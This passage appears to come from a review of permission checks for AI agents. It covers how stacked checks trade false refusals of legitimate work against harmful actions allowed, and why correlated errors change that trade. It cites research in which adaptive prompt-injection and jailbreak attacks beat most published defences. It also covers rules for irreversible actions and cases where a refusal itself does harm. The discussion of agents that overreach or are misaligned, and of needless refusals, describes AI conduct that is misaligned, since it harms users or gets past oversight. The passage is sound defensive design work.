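Requiring an action to pass more checks also blocks more legitimate work. If three checks each wrongly block 5% of legitimate actions, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. A task with ten legitimate actions then has a 79% chance of at least one wrong refusal, compared with 40% if there is only one check.

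In return, far fewer harmful actions should get through. If each check misses 10% of them, independent checks would all miss only 0.1³ = 0.1%. Both figures change when the checks tend to fail together:

| Overlap between the checks' errors | Legitimate actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Half of each check's errors affect all three | 9.8% | 5.0% |
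| All errors coincide | 5.0% | 10.0% |

In the middle row, 50 times as many harmful actions get through as in the first row. Checks are likely to share errors if one language model carries them all out, or if they all rely on the same forged email.

Attackers also look for errors that a defence's designers didn't test for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Willison discusses, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had let almost no attacks succeed, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Multiplying the original failure rates would have led people to expect several of these defences together to be nearly perfect. Beating several at once is harder than beating one, but the original rates can't be used to estimate how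 much harder.

The three bases also cover different causes of harm. If an honest agent is about to overreach, a provenance check might miss every case, while a task check might miss 10% of them and a disposition check 50%. Even if these errors were independent, 5% of the harmful actions would get through, compared with 0.1% if each check missed only 10%. Each check would also block some legitimate work, so adding one is worthwhile only if it catches enough harm that the others miss.

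Requiring an action to pass any two of the three checks would reduce refusals. With independent errors at the rates above, this rule would block only 0.7% of legitimate actions and allow 2.8% of harmful ones. But when only one basis is relevant to the danger, a harmful action that failed that check would still be allowed because it passed the other two.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

A score suits actions that a user can easily undo, such as editing a file under version control, because occasional mistakes there do less harm than constant refusals would. An irreversible action needs fixed rules that no score can override, because one mistake may be permanent.

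Surapani and colleagues recommend using both methods. They would give low-risk reads light checks and require the owner's renewed approval for actions such as payments, deletions and external messages. A risk score could add an approval step or extra logging to a permitted action, but it could never permit a forbidden one. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) likewise uses risk to rank permitted actions without relaxing the rules. Surapani and colleagues argue that even a failure rate of a few percent is unacceptable for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's guidance for companies says that controls must still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". A score that gives more access to agents that seem trustworthy may fail in that case.

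A plan can also mix reversible and irreversible actions. *POLAR* (2026) scores a plan's reversibility by its least reversible step, so nine edits that a user can undo don't make up for one that can't be undone.

Bhatia and Neuman want reversibility to be the main factor in setting a threshold, but they point out that a refusal can also do permanent harm. In their example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A human applicant could have negotiated or accepted the loss of privacy, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops. Zabolotnii also warns that refusing by default can delay medical care or deny someone a service.

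A host can make some actions reversible by saving an email as a draft or holding a payment for a day. When one agent delegates work to another, Bhatia and Neuman would attach instructions for undoing an action to the permission, so that the second agent receives both. They suspect that easy reversals could tempt developers to accept weaker checks, though nobody has measured this in working systems. They would therefore count every reversal against the agent's record even if no harm remained, as aviation safety programmes record near misses.
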